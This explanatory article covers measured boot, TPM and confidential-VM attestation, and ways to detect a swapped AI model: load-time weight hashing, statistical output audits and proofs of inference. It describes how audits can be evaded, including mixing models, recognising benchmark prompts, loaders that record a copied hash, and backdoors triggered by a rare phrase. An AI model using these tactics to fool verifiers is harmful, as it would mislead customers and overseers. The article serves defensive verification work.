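# Binding AI model weights to a measured boot chain to detect a swapped model at load time

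## What is measured boot, and why does it normally leave the model out?

Measured boot is a way of starting a computer that lets a remote party check later which software it started. Each piece of start-up software computes a fingerprint of the next piece and records it in protected hardware before handing over control. The hardware can then sign the record, and the remote party can check the signature. Engineers built the technique for firmware and operating systems, but customers of AI services would now like the same kind of evidence about a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that a model learns in training and that determine its answers.

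Suppose a company pays a provider to run an open-weight language model, one whose weights anybody can download. The provider's server starts the approved firmware, operating system and inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests with it). Shortly after start-up, the inference server reads 140 gigabytes of weights from a file on disk, but somebody has replaced that file with a fine-tuned copy of the same size and name. When the company asks for an attestation report, a signed statement of what the machine loaded, every fingerprint in it matches the expected one, just as it would have with the right file.

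*Model substitution* means running a model other than the one claimed. The substitute could be a smaller model, a fine-tuned or tampered one, or a quantised one (the same model stored at lower numerical precision, so it needs fewer resources to run). Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference on protected hardware, explains that ordinary attestation misses substitution because it measures the machine's state at launch, before the weights are read from disk.

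### Hashes

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. A hash function takes an input of any size and returns a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice in current machines, returns 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same output, and even the smallest change to the input gives an output that looks unrelated. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

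A hash works as evidence only if nobody can work backwards from it to an input that produces it, or find two different inputs that share the same hash (a *collision*). Older functions have lost the second property. TPM 1.2, the previous generation of the security chip described below, uses only SHA-1, for which researchers have found ways to produce collisions. If an attacker can engineer an implant with the same hash as the approved object, the check cannot detect the swap. For this reason, *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an Internet Engineering Task Force guide by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, recommends the newer TPM 2.0, which can use SHA-256.

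In measured boot, a *measurement* is a hash of a component that the machine records as evidence of what it loaded. A kernel's measurement identifies one exact file but doesn't indicate the file's performance or quality.

### From the first code to the kernel

The protected hardware in most servers is a TPM (trusted platform module), a small security chip with its own keys and storage. It contains platform configuration registers (PCRs), typically 24, each large enough to hold a single hash.

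When the machine resets, the processor starts at a fixed piece of code, the *root of trust for measurement*, which measures the firmware that runs next. Nothing runs earlier to measure the root of trust itself, so anyone relying on the record has to assume that it is sound. Fedorkow and colleagues state that if an attacker subverts the first measurement, none of the later ones can be trusted. Manufacturers protect the root of trust by other means, such as storing it in memory that nobody can rewrite or having the processor check it.

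The firmware then measures any drivers that come from add-in cards, followed by the boot loader, the small program that finds and starts the operating system. On Linux this is often GRUB. *Other Trusted Boot chains*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, describes how GRUB continues the chain by measuring each command it executes and the kernel command line, a string of settings it passes to the kernel. The command line matters later because an operator can put a hash of the weights in it. At every step, the running code hashes the next component and records the hash before running that component.

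The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) assigns registers 0 to 7 to firmware and leaves 8 to 15 to the operating system. Fedorkow and colleagues give the usual allocation a little further up:

| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The machine's own firmware, and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers from add-in devices, and their settings |
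| 4 and 5 | The boot loader, and its configuration, including the disk's partition table |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure boot policy |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the boot loader, including the kernel command line |
| 10 | Measurements by the running operating system |

TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* excludes from the registers any data that changes from one boot to the next, such as the clock, fan speed or battery level, and any data that identifies an individual machine, such as a serial number. If such data were included, two healthy machines with identical software would produce different records, and there would be no expected value to compare them with. When firmware cannot take one of the basic measurements, the Trusted Computing Group requires it to enter an error value into each of registers 0 to 7, which spoils them for the rest of that session.

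### The extend rule

Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. The only way to change one is to *extend* it:

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

Here H is the hash function, and the two bars mean the chip joins the old value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them. A single 32-byte register can therefore represent any number of measurements.

A toy version shows what the rule achieves. Instead of using H, it multiplies the old value by 3, adds the new measurement and keeps the last two digits. The firmware's measurement is 17, the boot loader's is 42 and the kernel's is 58. All three go into one register that starts at 0, though a real machine would spread them over several.

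- After the firmware: 3 × 0 + 17 = 17.
- After the boot loader: 3 × 17 + 42 = 93.
- After the kernel: 3 × 93 + 58 = 337, which leaves 37.

The approved value is 37. If the first two of the three measurements are swapped, the register goes from 42 to 43 to 87. The final value depends on the order of the measurements as well as their contents, so a machine that ran the right components in the wrong order would not pass.

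Suppose an attacker installs a different boot loader, with measurement 61. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register already holds 12 (3 × 17 + 61 = 112) when the attacker's code gets control. That code can only extend the register, not set it back to 17. Under the toy rule, extending is enough, because the bad loader can claim that the kernel's measurement was 1, and 3 × 12 + 1 gives 37, the approved value. A real hash function is designed to prevent this. With SHA-256, the attacker would need some x for which H(current value || x) equals the approved value, and no known method does better than guessing, which would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. The bad loader's own entry stays in the record whatever the loader does next.

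A malicious boot stage, such as a compromised loader, can lie about everything it measures, so the only reliable sign of trouble is the entry that the previous stage recorded about it. Likewise, a hash of the model weights is only as trustworthy as the program that computed it.

Under the Trusted Computing Group's specification, an attacker also cannot clear registers 0 to 15 without resetting the whole machine. A machine reset sends the processor back to the root of trust, which begins measuring from the start.

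### Secure boot is a different mechanism

People often use measured boot and secure boot together, and often confuse them. With secure boot, the firmware holds a database of approved signing keys and another of forbidden ones, checks each start-up program against both, and refuses to run any program that fails. Measured boot doesn't block programs, so a server with measured boot alone will start a malicious kernel and accurately record its hash.

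Secure boot has the opposite weakness. It can block software during boot, but by itself it gives a remote party no evidence of what ran. It also accepts any properly signed kernel that isn't on its forbidden list, even an old one with a known vulnerability. Measured boot would record exactly which kernel ran.

Measured boot records information about secure boot in register 7. According to TianoCore, the firmware measures the secure boot databases into that register, along with the database entry it used to approve each program. A remote party can therefore see whether secure boot was on and whose key was used to verify the boot loader. None of this covers the model weights, because secure boot checks the signatures of executable programs and a weight file is data.

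### Logs, quotes and nonces

A register's final value on a real machine depends on a long series of measurements. *PCR Boot Events*, from the documentation of the open-source networking project strongSwan, reproduces the record of one Ubuntu machine's start-up, in which 136 entries went into the registers. Nobody can recover those entries from the final hashes, so the firmware also keeps an *event log* in ordinary memory, with the measurement and a short description for every extend.

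Nobody signs the log, and malware could edit it, so a checker replays it to detect changes. The checker applies the extend rule to the logged measurements in order and compares the result with the register values that the TPM signed. In the toy example, a machine that ran the bad loader and then the normal kernel ends up with a register value of 94 (3 × 12 + 58). If an attacker edits the log to list 17, 42 and 58, it replays to 37, which doesn't match the signed value of 94.

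*Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a 2026 practitioner's essay from Unmitigated Risk, notes that the hash leaves out the event types and descriptions, so somebody can alter them without changing a register. If an entry's hash is unfamiliar, its description is therefore not evidence of what was measured.

Comparing the final register values with a list of good ones, without reading the log, works for early start-up, where a fixed set of components runs in a fixed order. It becomes impractical in a varied fleet because there are too many valid combinations. Unmitigated Risk counts 72 for a single hardware model with three firmware versions, two boot loaders, four kernels and three initial disk images, and 360 for five such models. Once an operating system is running, the order of events can also differ between two boots of identical software. Most large services therefore read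 the log and judge it entry by entry.

The *quote* is the signed part of the evidence, the TPM's version of an attestation report. The *verifier* is the party that checks the quote, and the *reference value* is the hash the verifier expects to find.

1. The verifier picks a random number that it has never used before, a *nonce*, and sends it to the machine with a list of the registers it wants.
2. The TPM signs the state of those registers together with the nonce, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip. In TPM 2.0, as the tutorial *TPM2 Quote* explains, the signature covers a hash of the selected register values, and the machine sends the values themselves alongside, unsigned.
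3. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, confirms that the values it received hash to what the TPM signed, replays the log against those values, and compares the important entries with its reference values.

A failure at any of these checks is a reason to distrust the machine. The quote passes through operating-system software on its way from the TPM to the network, but that software cannot alter the quote without invalidating the signature.

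The nonce prevents replay. Without it, a machine could boot the expected software, save its quote, restart with different software and send the old quote to anyone who asks. The quote has to contain a number that the verifier has just chosen, so the TPM must have signed it after the request.

The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but not when the measured events happened. Fedorkow and colleagues say that their procedure provides no direct link between the time of an event and the time of its attestation. A server that last started 90 days ago will answer today's nonce with an accurate account of that boot. If it has since read a dozen models from disk and nothing extended a register when it did, today's quote contains no trace of them.

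### The confidential virtual machine route

Much AI inference runs in data centres that the customer does not own, often on virtual machines that share a physical computer with others. The *host* (the physical machine, the hypervisor that manages the virtual machines, and the operator who controls both) can ordinarily read and change anything inside a virtual machine. A *confidential virtual machine* is one whose memory the processor protects from the host. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

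These have their own attestation, which does not need a TPM chip. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works on Intel hardware. When the hypervisor requests a new virtual machine, Intel's trusted firmware, the TDX module, builds it and, while doing so, computes a hash of its initial contents, called the *launch measurement*. The host decides what to load, so an untrustworthy host may load something hostile, but it cannot falsify the hash of what it loaded.

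Later, software inside the virtual machine can request a report. The processor collects the measurements of the virtual machine and the TDX module and protects them with a keyed checksum, because the report must pass through the untrusted hypervisor to reach a separate protected program called the quoting enclave. The quoting enclave verifies the checksum and turns the report into a signed quote that a remote verifier can check.

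The report can hold information about software in up to three places. The first is the launch measurement (MRTD on Intel, MEASUREMENT on AMD), which stays fixed for the life of the virtual machine. The second, found only on Intel, is a small set of run-time registers called RTMRs, which follow the extend rule and work much like PCRs. The basic AMD report has no equivalent, but operators who want one can run a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the chip, inside the protected machine. The third is a small field (REPORTDATA on Intel, REPORT_DATA on AMD) that the requesting software fills with bytes it chooses, with room for little more than a nonce or a hash.

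The processor signs that last field without checking its contents. If a program writes a model's hash there, the signature shows only that some program in that virtual machine supplied those bytes. Whether they are the hash of the model in use depends on the program, which the verifier has to identify from the other measurements in the same report.

The launch measurement covers whatever the operator puts into the initial image. This may be the kernel, its command line and the basic file system, or only virtual firmware, which then measures the later stages into run-time registers. Each image gives one predictable hash, so a verifier can often match it exactly and avoid the many combinations of measurements found in physical fleets. A virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as whatever hosts it. If it runs in an ordinary hypervisor, the untrusted host also controls its registers.

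### Where the weights drop out

On both routes, the record normally ends before the model is loaded. *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, part of the documentation for the open-source private inference project BlindLlama, lists firmware, boot loaders and critical system files as what a TPM-equipped server measures by default. The project's own server separately adds a hash of the weights to the registers, along with a hash of the server's code.

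Measured boot normally leaves the model out because it is designed to cover how a device starts. Fedorkow and colleagues state the goal as measuring all the code that executes during start-up, plus any configuration that affects the device's security, so that no unmeasured code can subvert the chain. A weight file is neither, since the processor never executes it as a program and the machine boots equally well without it. By the time an inference server opens the file, the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and kernel have already been recorded. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture, which supplies the entries in register 10, continues measuring after start-up. However, it mainly records the programs that a machine launches, and operators must configure it to cover weight files.

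Size and storage also push the weights out. Tinfoil's tests of its own system used models from 549 megabytes (Gemma 3 270M) to 554 gigabytes (Kimi K2), where a kernel is typically some tens of megabytes. An operator could build the weights into the virtual machine's image, but every model would then need its own image with its own launch measurement, although most of the contents would be the same. Tinfoil considered this and decided to keep one image for the common software and attach the models as separate disks. (Its remedy for the gap is to put a single hash that commits to the whole disk, the root hash of a Merkle tree, into the measured kernel command line, and to have the kernel component dm-verity check every block against it.)

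Separate storage also helps a dishonest host. The processor protects a confidential virtual machine's memory but not its disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume in their threat model that an attacker who controls the host can tamper with data in external storage at any time. Such an attacker can change the model file before the inference server reads it, without having to break the processor or forge a quote.

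Suppose two servers start from the same image, one with Gemma 3 270M on its attached disk and the other with Kimi K2, whose files are about a thousand times larger. Unless someone has added a step to hash the weights or fixed their hash in advance, both servers produce the same launch measurement and register values, and a verifier cannot tell from the reports which is which. Measuring a configuration that names the model does not help much. If a line in it tells the inference server to load the files in a folder called "kimi-k2", the measurement fixes the folder's name, but whoever controls the disk still chooses the files inside it.

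## Who might swap a model, and can its outputs give the swap away?

Several people may be able to change the weights that a server loads, for different reasons. The table below covers five of them. It assumes a *load-time hash check*, in which the machine hashes the weights as it reads them and puts the hash in its attestation report, and a verifier compares that hash with a reference value.

| Who | Access | Motive | Would the check expose the swap? |
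|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who alters stored weights | Can write to the disk or online store that holds the file | Sabotage, or a backdoor to trigger later | Yes, since any changed byte changes the hash |
| Malicious host | Controls the disk, network and hypervisor, but not the memory of a confidential virtual machine | Sabotage, or renting out less computing power than the tenant paid for | Yes, if the hashing happens inside the protected machine |
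| Insider who changes the deployment | Has valid credentials for the server's files and settings | A grudge, a bribe, coercion, or a shortcut under pressure | Only if the insider cannot also change the reference value |
| Supplier of a poisoned file | No access to the server, but produces the file before anybody approves it | A backdoor in every system that uses the file | No, because the poisoned file is the one with the approved hash |
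| Provider that saves money | Owns the hardware and the software, and decides where each request goes | Lower running costs | Yes on the machine that the customer checks, though the provider could answer from another one or physically attack the hardware |

Whether customers can detect a swap by an insider depends on how the company divides up permissions. If an engineer replaces only the weight file, the next load produces a different hash, and customers who compare it with the published reference value see the mismatch. But if the same engineer can also publish reference values, she can release a new one with the new file, and customers will take the swap for an ordinary update.

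Most published research on swaps is about providers that swap models to save money. It's hard to know how common this is, but there is some evidence from the grey market. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer doesn't sell it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints (each offering one named model) from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

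Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports but doesn't prove a claim about which model is running, and cannot establish what the operator intended. They also decline to extend their results to the other 14 services. We can infer even less about official providers from the figures.

A provider can also save money without changing the weight file. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the likely cheats as using a smaller or quantised model, skipping some of the model's layers, cutting off the start of a long conversation, reducing the reasoning budget and returning a cached answer to a similar question. The server can do any of the last four with the right file loaded. Some inference servers can also quantise a full-precision file in memory as they load it, so the file's hash matches even though the model runs at 8 bits. To catch these cheats, a verifier needs measurements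 of the inference server and its settings as well as a hash of the weights.

### Detection, prevention and secrecy

A hash in an attestation report, like the rest of measured boot, can only detect a swap. If nobody reads the report, the wrong model keeps running. To prevent a swap, a component inside the machine has to reject data that doesn't match the expected hash, as dm-verity does in Tinfoil's system.

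A hash check also doesn't protect the *secrecy* of weights, because a thief can copy a weight file without changing its hash. It checks only their *integrity*, meaning that they are the approved weights. Many forms of disk encryption keep a file's contents secret but don't detect whether somebody has altered the encrypted data.

An open-weight model needs only integrity, but the developer of a closed model usually wants confidentiality as well. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes confidential inference as a set of tools for protecting the company's model weights and its users' data.

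### Auditing the outputs

Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, so it would help if customers could recognise a model from its answers alone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested most of the methods available at the time.

They set up the audit as a statistical test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives response y to prompt x, and let P_actual(y|x) be the probability that the API gives it. The null hypothesis is that the provider is honest:

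P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that users might send

The alternative is that the two probabilities differ for at least some prompts. The auditor sees only samples of text, not the probabilities, and usually needs a trusted copy of the advertised model to produce samples for comparison.

A provider that wants to pass the test has several ways to make it harder:

- **Quantisation.** The provider serves a quantised copy of the right model, whose outputs differ only slightly from the original's.
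- **Random mixing.** The real model answers a share p of requests and a cheaper one answers the rest, so the auditor samples from p × P_spec + (1 − p) × P_alt, where P_alt describes the cheaper model.
- **Benchmark evasion.** The provider recognises likely audit questions, such as items from a well-known test set, and sends only those to the real model.
- **Withholding information.** The provider removes features that auditors rely on, such as the probabilities of individual tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

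Cai and colleagues first trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its 8-bit version. They used four models, two 8-bit formats and four kinds of classifier, with 10,000 training samples from each version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%, where guessing would give 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same series with about 80%, so the failure is specific to quantisation.

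Asking the model who it is works even less well. In 500 queries per model, the answers gave a family name and a developer but no reliable details. Questions about parameter count or precision had a success rate below 5%. A provider can also put "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in the hidden instructions, and most of the models then gave that identity most of the time.

A more principled approach is to compare the two distributions of text directly. One such test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures whether responses from the API resemble each other more than they resemble responses from the trusted copy. It counts two responses as similar when they have the same tokens in the same positions. On smaller models, its power (the chance of detecting a swap) stayed below 0.2 even when every response came from a quantised model.

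The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when the provider mixed models so that 20% of responses came from the quantised version. The test flags an honest provider at the same rate. This drop is expected because squared MMD scales with the square of the swapped share, so a 20% swap produces 4% (0.2²) of the squared MMD of a full swap.

Benchmark scores changed very little. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version of Qwen2 72B scored slightly higher than the original. Across 100 prompts, the responses of real APIs never exactly matched those of a local copy, even with *greedy* output, where the model always picks its most likely token. Small differences in hardware and software are enough to change a token, which changes everything after it.

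Token probabilities gave the best signal because they respond to even small changes in the weights. But they also vary somewhat between GPUs and software versions, and the auditor needs the advertised weights to know what the probabilities should be. Of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four returned no token probabilities.

### What auditors added in 2026

Those results come from Llama 3-generation models. The most discouraging ones concern 8-bit quantisation, which is about the subtlest swap that saves a provider money. Auditors have since become much better at detecting when a cheaper model has been substituted.

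One problem in 2025 was that honest providers differ from each other. They choose their own temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), add default instructions and discourage repetition, usually without telling anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with this by looking for individual responses that don't fit. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each returned response:

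z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the advertised model assigned to it. An unusual temperature shifts the scores of all responses together, so the method first finds the temperature that best centres the scores. It then counts the responses that still have a z-score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than legitimate settings would produce.

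The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints they judged honest, which served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. In 13 of 16 settings, the method used 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, and had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that swapped the model for 10% of its traffic. An adapted MMD test had no power under the same conditions.

But *API-TAIL* counts changes of precision as legitimate, so it isn't designed to catch quantisation. It also almost completely missed one substitute, the previous release of Qwen, served from the developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. Even when that model answered a quarter of the requests, the chance of catching it was 7%.

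*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports more success detecting quantisation. It tested replacing a 16-bit version of a very small Qwen model with a 4-bit one. On a prompt that allows many different answers, 42% of the swapped responses were detected, so if a provider swaps 10% of requests, an auditor needs about 72 queries for a 95% chance of catching it. On a prompt with few likely answers, the detection rate was 6%, barely above the false-positive rate of about 5%. The size of the effect also depended on the model. These findings don't overturn the 2025 result, because 4 bits is a much cruder reduction than 8.

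An auditor without the weights can instead compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official API. *KBF* (2026) describes doing this with questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, chosen so that the real model answers consistently and, where possible, a cheaper one answers differently. The method caught all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls, though zero out of 16 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 17%. It also can't catch a developer that swaps the model behind its own official API, because the reference would change too.

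A cooperating provider can put a hidden signal in the text. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to mark the reasoning summaries that some services show beside an answer. Each model gets a secret set of words that it uses slightly more often, and an auditor with the key counts them. On models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of swaps, depending on the subject, with a 1% false alarm rate. Rewriting the summaries through another language cut the detection rate to 79%. When a provider trained a substitute to imitate the signal, up to 63% of its fakes passed the check. The signal covers only the summary, so a different model could have written the answer.

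All of this work is meant to detect cheap substitutes. It would do little against an intruder who fine-tunes a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The null hypothesis is then false, because the outputs differ for some prompts, but the auditor would detect this only if one of those prompts happened to be in the audit. If the phrase appears in one request in a million, an audit of 200 ordinary requests has a 0.02% chance of including it. A hash check detects the altered file whether or not anyone triggers the backdoor.

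### Proving the computation

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues propose using such proofs against providers that secretly deploy smaller models. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short value that ties it to one set of weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware.

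The obstacle has always been the amount of computation that proofs require. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass (one run through the network) of Llama 2 13B. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the state of the art as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

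That changed in November, when Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

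Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists the limits Anthropic gives for the prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only with mixture-of-experts models (which use just part of the network for each token), and hides the weights but not the architecture. The proof applies only to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling, whereas commercial services normally use floating-point numbers.

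Because of that last limit, an honest provider could run exactly the right weights in the usual floating-point arithmetic and still be unable to meet the strict standard. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 floating-point replies with the whole-number model's preferred tokens, and none matched at every position.

Other systems relax one requirement or another:

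- *Sable* (2026) gives up zero knowledge, which may be acceptable for an open-weight model because it has no secret weights. Its proofs of Qwen2.5-32B take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's, though part of that comes from a faster GPU.
- Song proves facts about the floating-point computation that the provider actually ran, by checking a random sample of it. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to a tenth makes the proofs about 6.6 times more expensive.
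- Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, open only a path of neurons through the network. In their comparison on Llama 2 7B, committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, where zkLLM needed 388 seconds for its proof. One such opening checks only a small part of the work.

An auditor can also ask for proof of only a few replies. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and asks for proof only after the reply has arrived. A provider that cheats to save money has to cheat often, so a small random sample should include some of the cheating.

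1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. With every reply, it sends a commitment to the *logits*, the scores that the model gave to each possible next token.
3. For an audited reply, it reruns the full-precision model along the same sequence of tokens and proves how far the committed logits are from the correct ones.
4. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens are far off.

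For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens at the normal 16-bit precision, 1.7% at 8 bits, and 11% when Llama 3 8B answered instead. The distance can therefore distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit serving, which the text classifiers of 2025 could not do.

The number of audits follows from how often a bad reply gets flagged. If the provider cheats on a share α of requests and the test flags a share d of the bad replies, the auditor needs about

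N = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − α × d)

requests for a 95% chance of at least one flag. With α = 10% and d = 1%, N is about 3,000. The measured rates were better than that. For 8-bit quantisation the lowest d was 1.3%, which gives about 2,300 requests, and for a smaller model it was 42%, which gives about 70. Guo and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate at below one in 100,000, but they had to extrapolate it from a few thousand requests.

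The provider loses at most 1% of its throughput, because it only records data and rarely has to prove anything. The design doesn't depend on trusted hardware in principle, but the prototype produced its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave, which was 400 to 900 times slower than ordinary GPU inference. Replacing the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust Intel but take substantially more computation. The threat model excludes anyone who cheats on fewer than 10% of requests or is willing to spend extra money, so it doesn't cover a saboteur.

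### What each approach requires of the provider

| Approach | What the provider has to do | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of ordinary outputs | Nothing | The advertised weights or an official API |
| Marked summaries | Register each model and run the auditor's add-on when it writes summaries | A secret key |
| Proofs of randomly chosen replies | Commit to a model, log up to about 1 kilobyte per token, and answer audits | Requests that the provider can't recognise as audits |
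| A proof with every reply | Commit to a model, serve a version that the proof covers, and pay for the extra computation | The commitment and an ordinary processor |
| An attested hash of the weights | Use hardware that supports attestation, hash the weights and let others inspect the software | A reference value |

Only the first approach works when the provider refuses to take part. It is also the only one a customer can use today on any API whose weights or official version are available, which probably explains why so much of the research has gone into it.

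Much of the burden of using an attested hash comes from the hardware. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 with its memory protections on and lost 15% of throughput with one request at a time, but less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs. Song objects that this kind of attestation ties the provider to particular GPUs, excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and requires customers to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. The provider can keep the weights private, but it has to publish its inference program or let outsiders examine it, because customers rely on that program to hash the weights correctly.

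## How does a machine hash a model at load and put the hash in its attestation?

The most direct way to get a model into an attestation report is to have the program that loads the weights hash them as well. On a confidential virtual machine, this works as follows:

1. The processor or its trusted firmware measures the virtual machine's image, and the machine starts. The image contains the *loader*, the part of the inference server that reads the weights.
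2. The loader reads the weight files from the untrusted disk into protected memory.
3. It hashes the bytes that are now in memory.
4. It records the hash somewhere that the attestation report covers.
5. It passes the same bytes to the accelerator, and the server starts answering requests.
6. When a verifier sends a nonce, the machine returns a signed report with the image's measurement and the model's hash. The verifier compares both with its reference values.

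A server with an ordinary TPM can follow the same steps, except that the PCRs hold the loader's measurement and nothing protects the server's memory from the host.

A large model usually comes as several weight files, plus a configuration file and a tokeniser (the component that cuts text into tokens). The loader has to process them in a fixed order, or two servers could report different hashes for the same model. One simple scheme is to hash each file, sort the hashes by file name and hash the sorted list.

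### Registers and the caller-supplied field

The loader can extend a PCR with the model's hash. On Intel's confidential virtual machines, it can instead extend one of the four run-time registers, the last of which is by convention reserved for applications. Either way, if the server later loads and hashes another model, it adds a second entry without removing the first.

The other option is to put the hash in the report's caller-supplied field. On Intel this field holds 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256 hashes, so a loader with more hashes to report puts in a single hash of the whole list and sends the list separately. The verifier then has no log to replay. But the field doesn't keep earlier values, because whichever program requests a report fills it in afresh.

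This difference matters if the weight file is malicious. Some weight formats, including the pickle files that PyTorch has long used, can run code as they load. Suppose somebody swaps in a pickle file whose code takes over the inference server. The intruder cannot remove the file's hash if the loader extended a register with it before opening the file, but can replace it with the approved hash if the loader only kept it in a variable until the next report. Measured boot's rule of recording each component before running it therefore suits weights too.

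### BlindLlama and AICert

Two early designs from the company Mithril Security used PCRs. In the first, BlindLlama, the server extends the registers with hashes of its code, its weights and its TLS certificate, which identifies it on encrypted connections. It then puts a TPM quote and the certificates needed to check the quote into a "proof file". The client checks this file before connecting, starting with whether the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM.

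That first check was weak because Azure, the Microsoft cloud on which BlindLlama ran, had not signed an endorsement of the TPM's attestation key, according to BlindLlama's documentation. Without an endorsement, a client can't distinguish a real TPM's key from one that an impostor generated on a laptop, and the impostor can sign any register values with that key.

Even with that fixed, the design would protect against only some of the people who might swap a model. According to Mithril Security's *Trust model*, BlindLlama users don't have to trust the AI provider. They must still trust the cloud company, because it runs the hypervisor and the virtual TPM.

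AICert applies the same method to training. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* points out that nobody can check a claimed training run by repeating it, because training isn't deterministic and costs too much to redo. AICert therefore records the run as it happens. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, the machine downloads the base model and other inputs, hashes them into register 14, trains, and hashes the results into register 8.

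AICert's client library compares the registers for the software stack with known values. It has no known values for a customer's own inputs and outputs, so users have to check those hashes by hand. For some input files, the documented check compares SHA-1 hashes, which is a weak choice because SHA-1 has known collisions.

Neither project appears to be an established product. The code for the original client, Mithril Security's *blind_llama_client* (2023), had last changed in July 2024 when an index of open-source software recorded it in May 2025. The successor's instructions, Mithril Security's *Quick tour for BlindLlama-v2 OpenAI* (2023), call it a prototype, and its code had last changed in March 2025 when the index recorded it that April. Mithril Security's website still lists BlindLlama and AICert as products. The company has also announced *AICert v1.0*, but another of its pages describes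 AICert as in development and invites readers to sign up for a beta test.

BlindLlama-v2 also abandoned hashing at load. It stores the weights on a disk that the machine checks block by block against a root hash. The next section covers this method.

### The honest-loader condition

Like the caller-supplied field, a register accepts any value that software sends it. A loader is supposed to hash the weights it loads and record the result, but it could instead copy the approved model's hash from the developer's website, record that and load a different model. The register would hold the same value as if the approved model had been loaded, and the signature would still be valid.

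The two machines differ only in the measurement of the loader. A model's hash is therefore evidence only if the same report identifies the program that computed it and the verifier has reason to believe this program hashes exactly what it loads. We can call this the *honest-loader condition*. As with any boot stage, a component already in the chain has to measure the loader before it runs.

Chantasantitam and colleagues, in their design for Intel hardware, consider an attack in which the host starts an image with a backdoor that misreports the model. The launch measurement in the quote would reveal the altered image.

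Someone still has to read the approved code to establish that it is trustworthy. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* says that users have to trust that there are no backdoors in AICert's operating system, its server or the client library that does the checking, and it asks the community to inspect all three.

The image must also keep out other software while it is running. If an approved image lets an administrator log in, she can wait for the correct model to load, then load another one or request a report with a hash of her choice, without changing the launch measurement. To address this, BlindLlama-v2's production image has no shell or remote login, so the network service is the only way in.

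### Letting the kernel do the hashing

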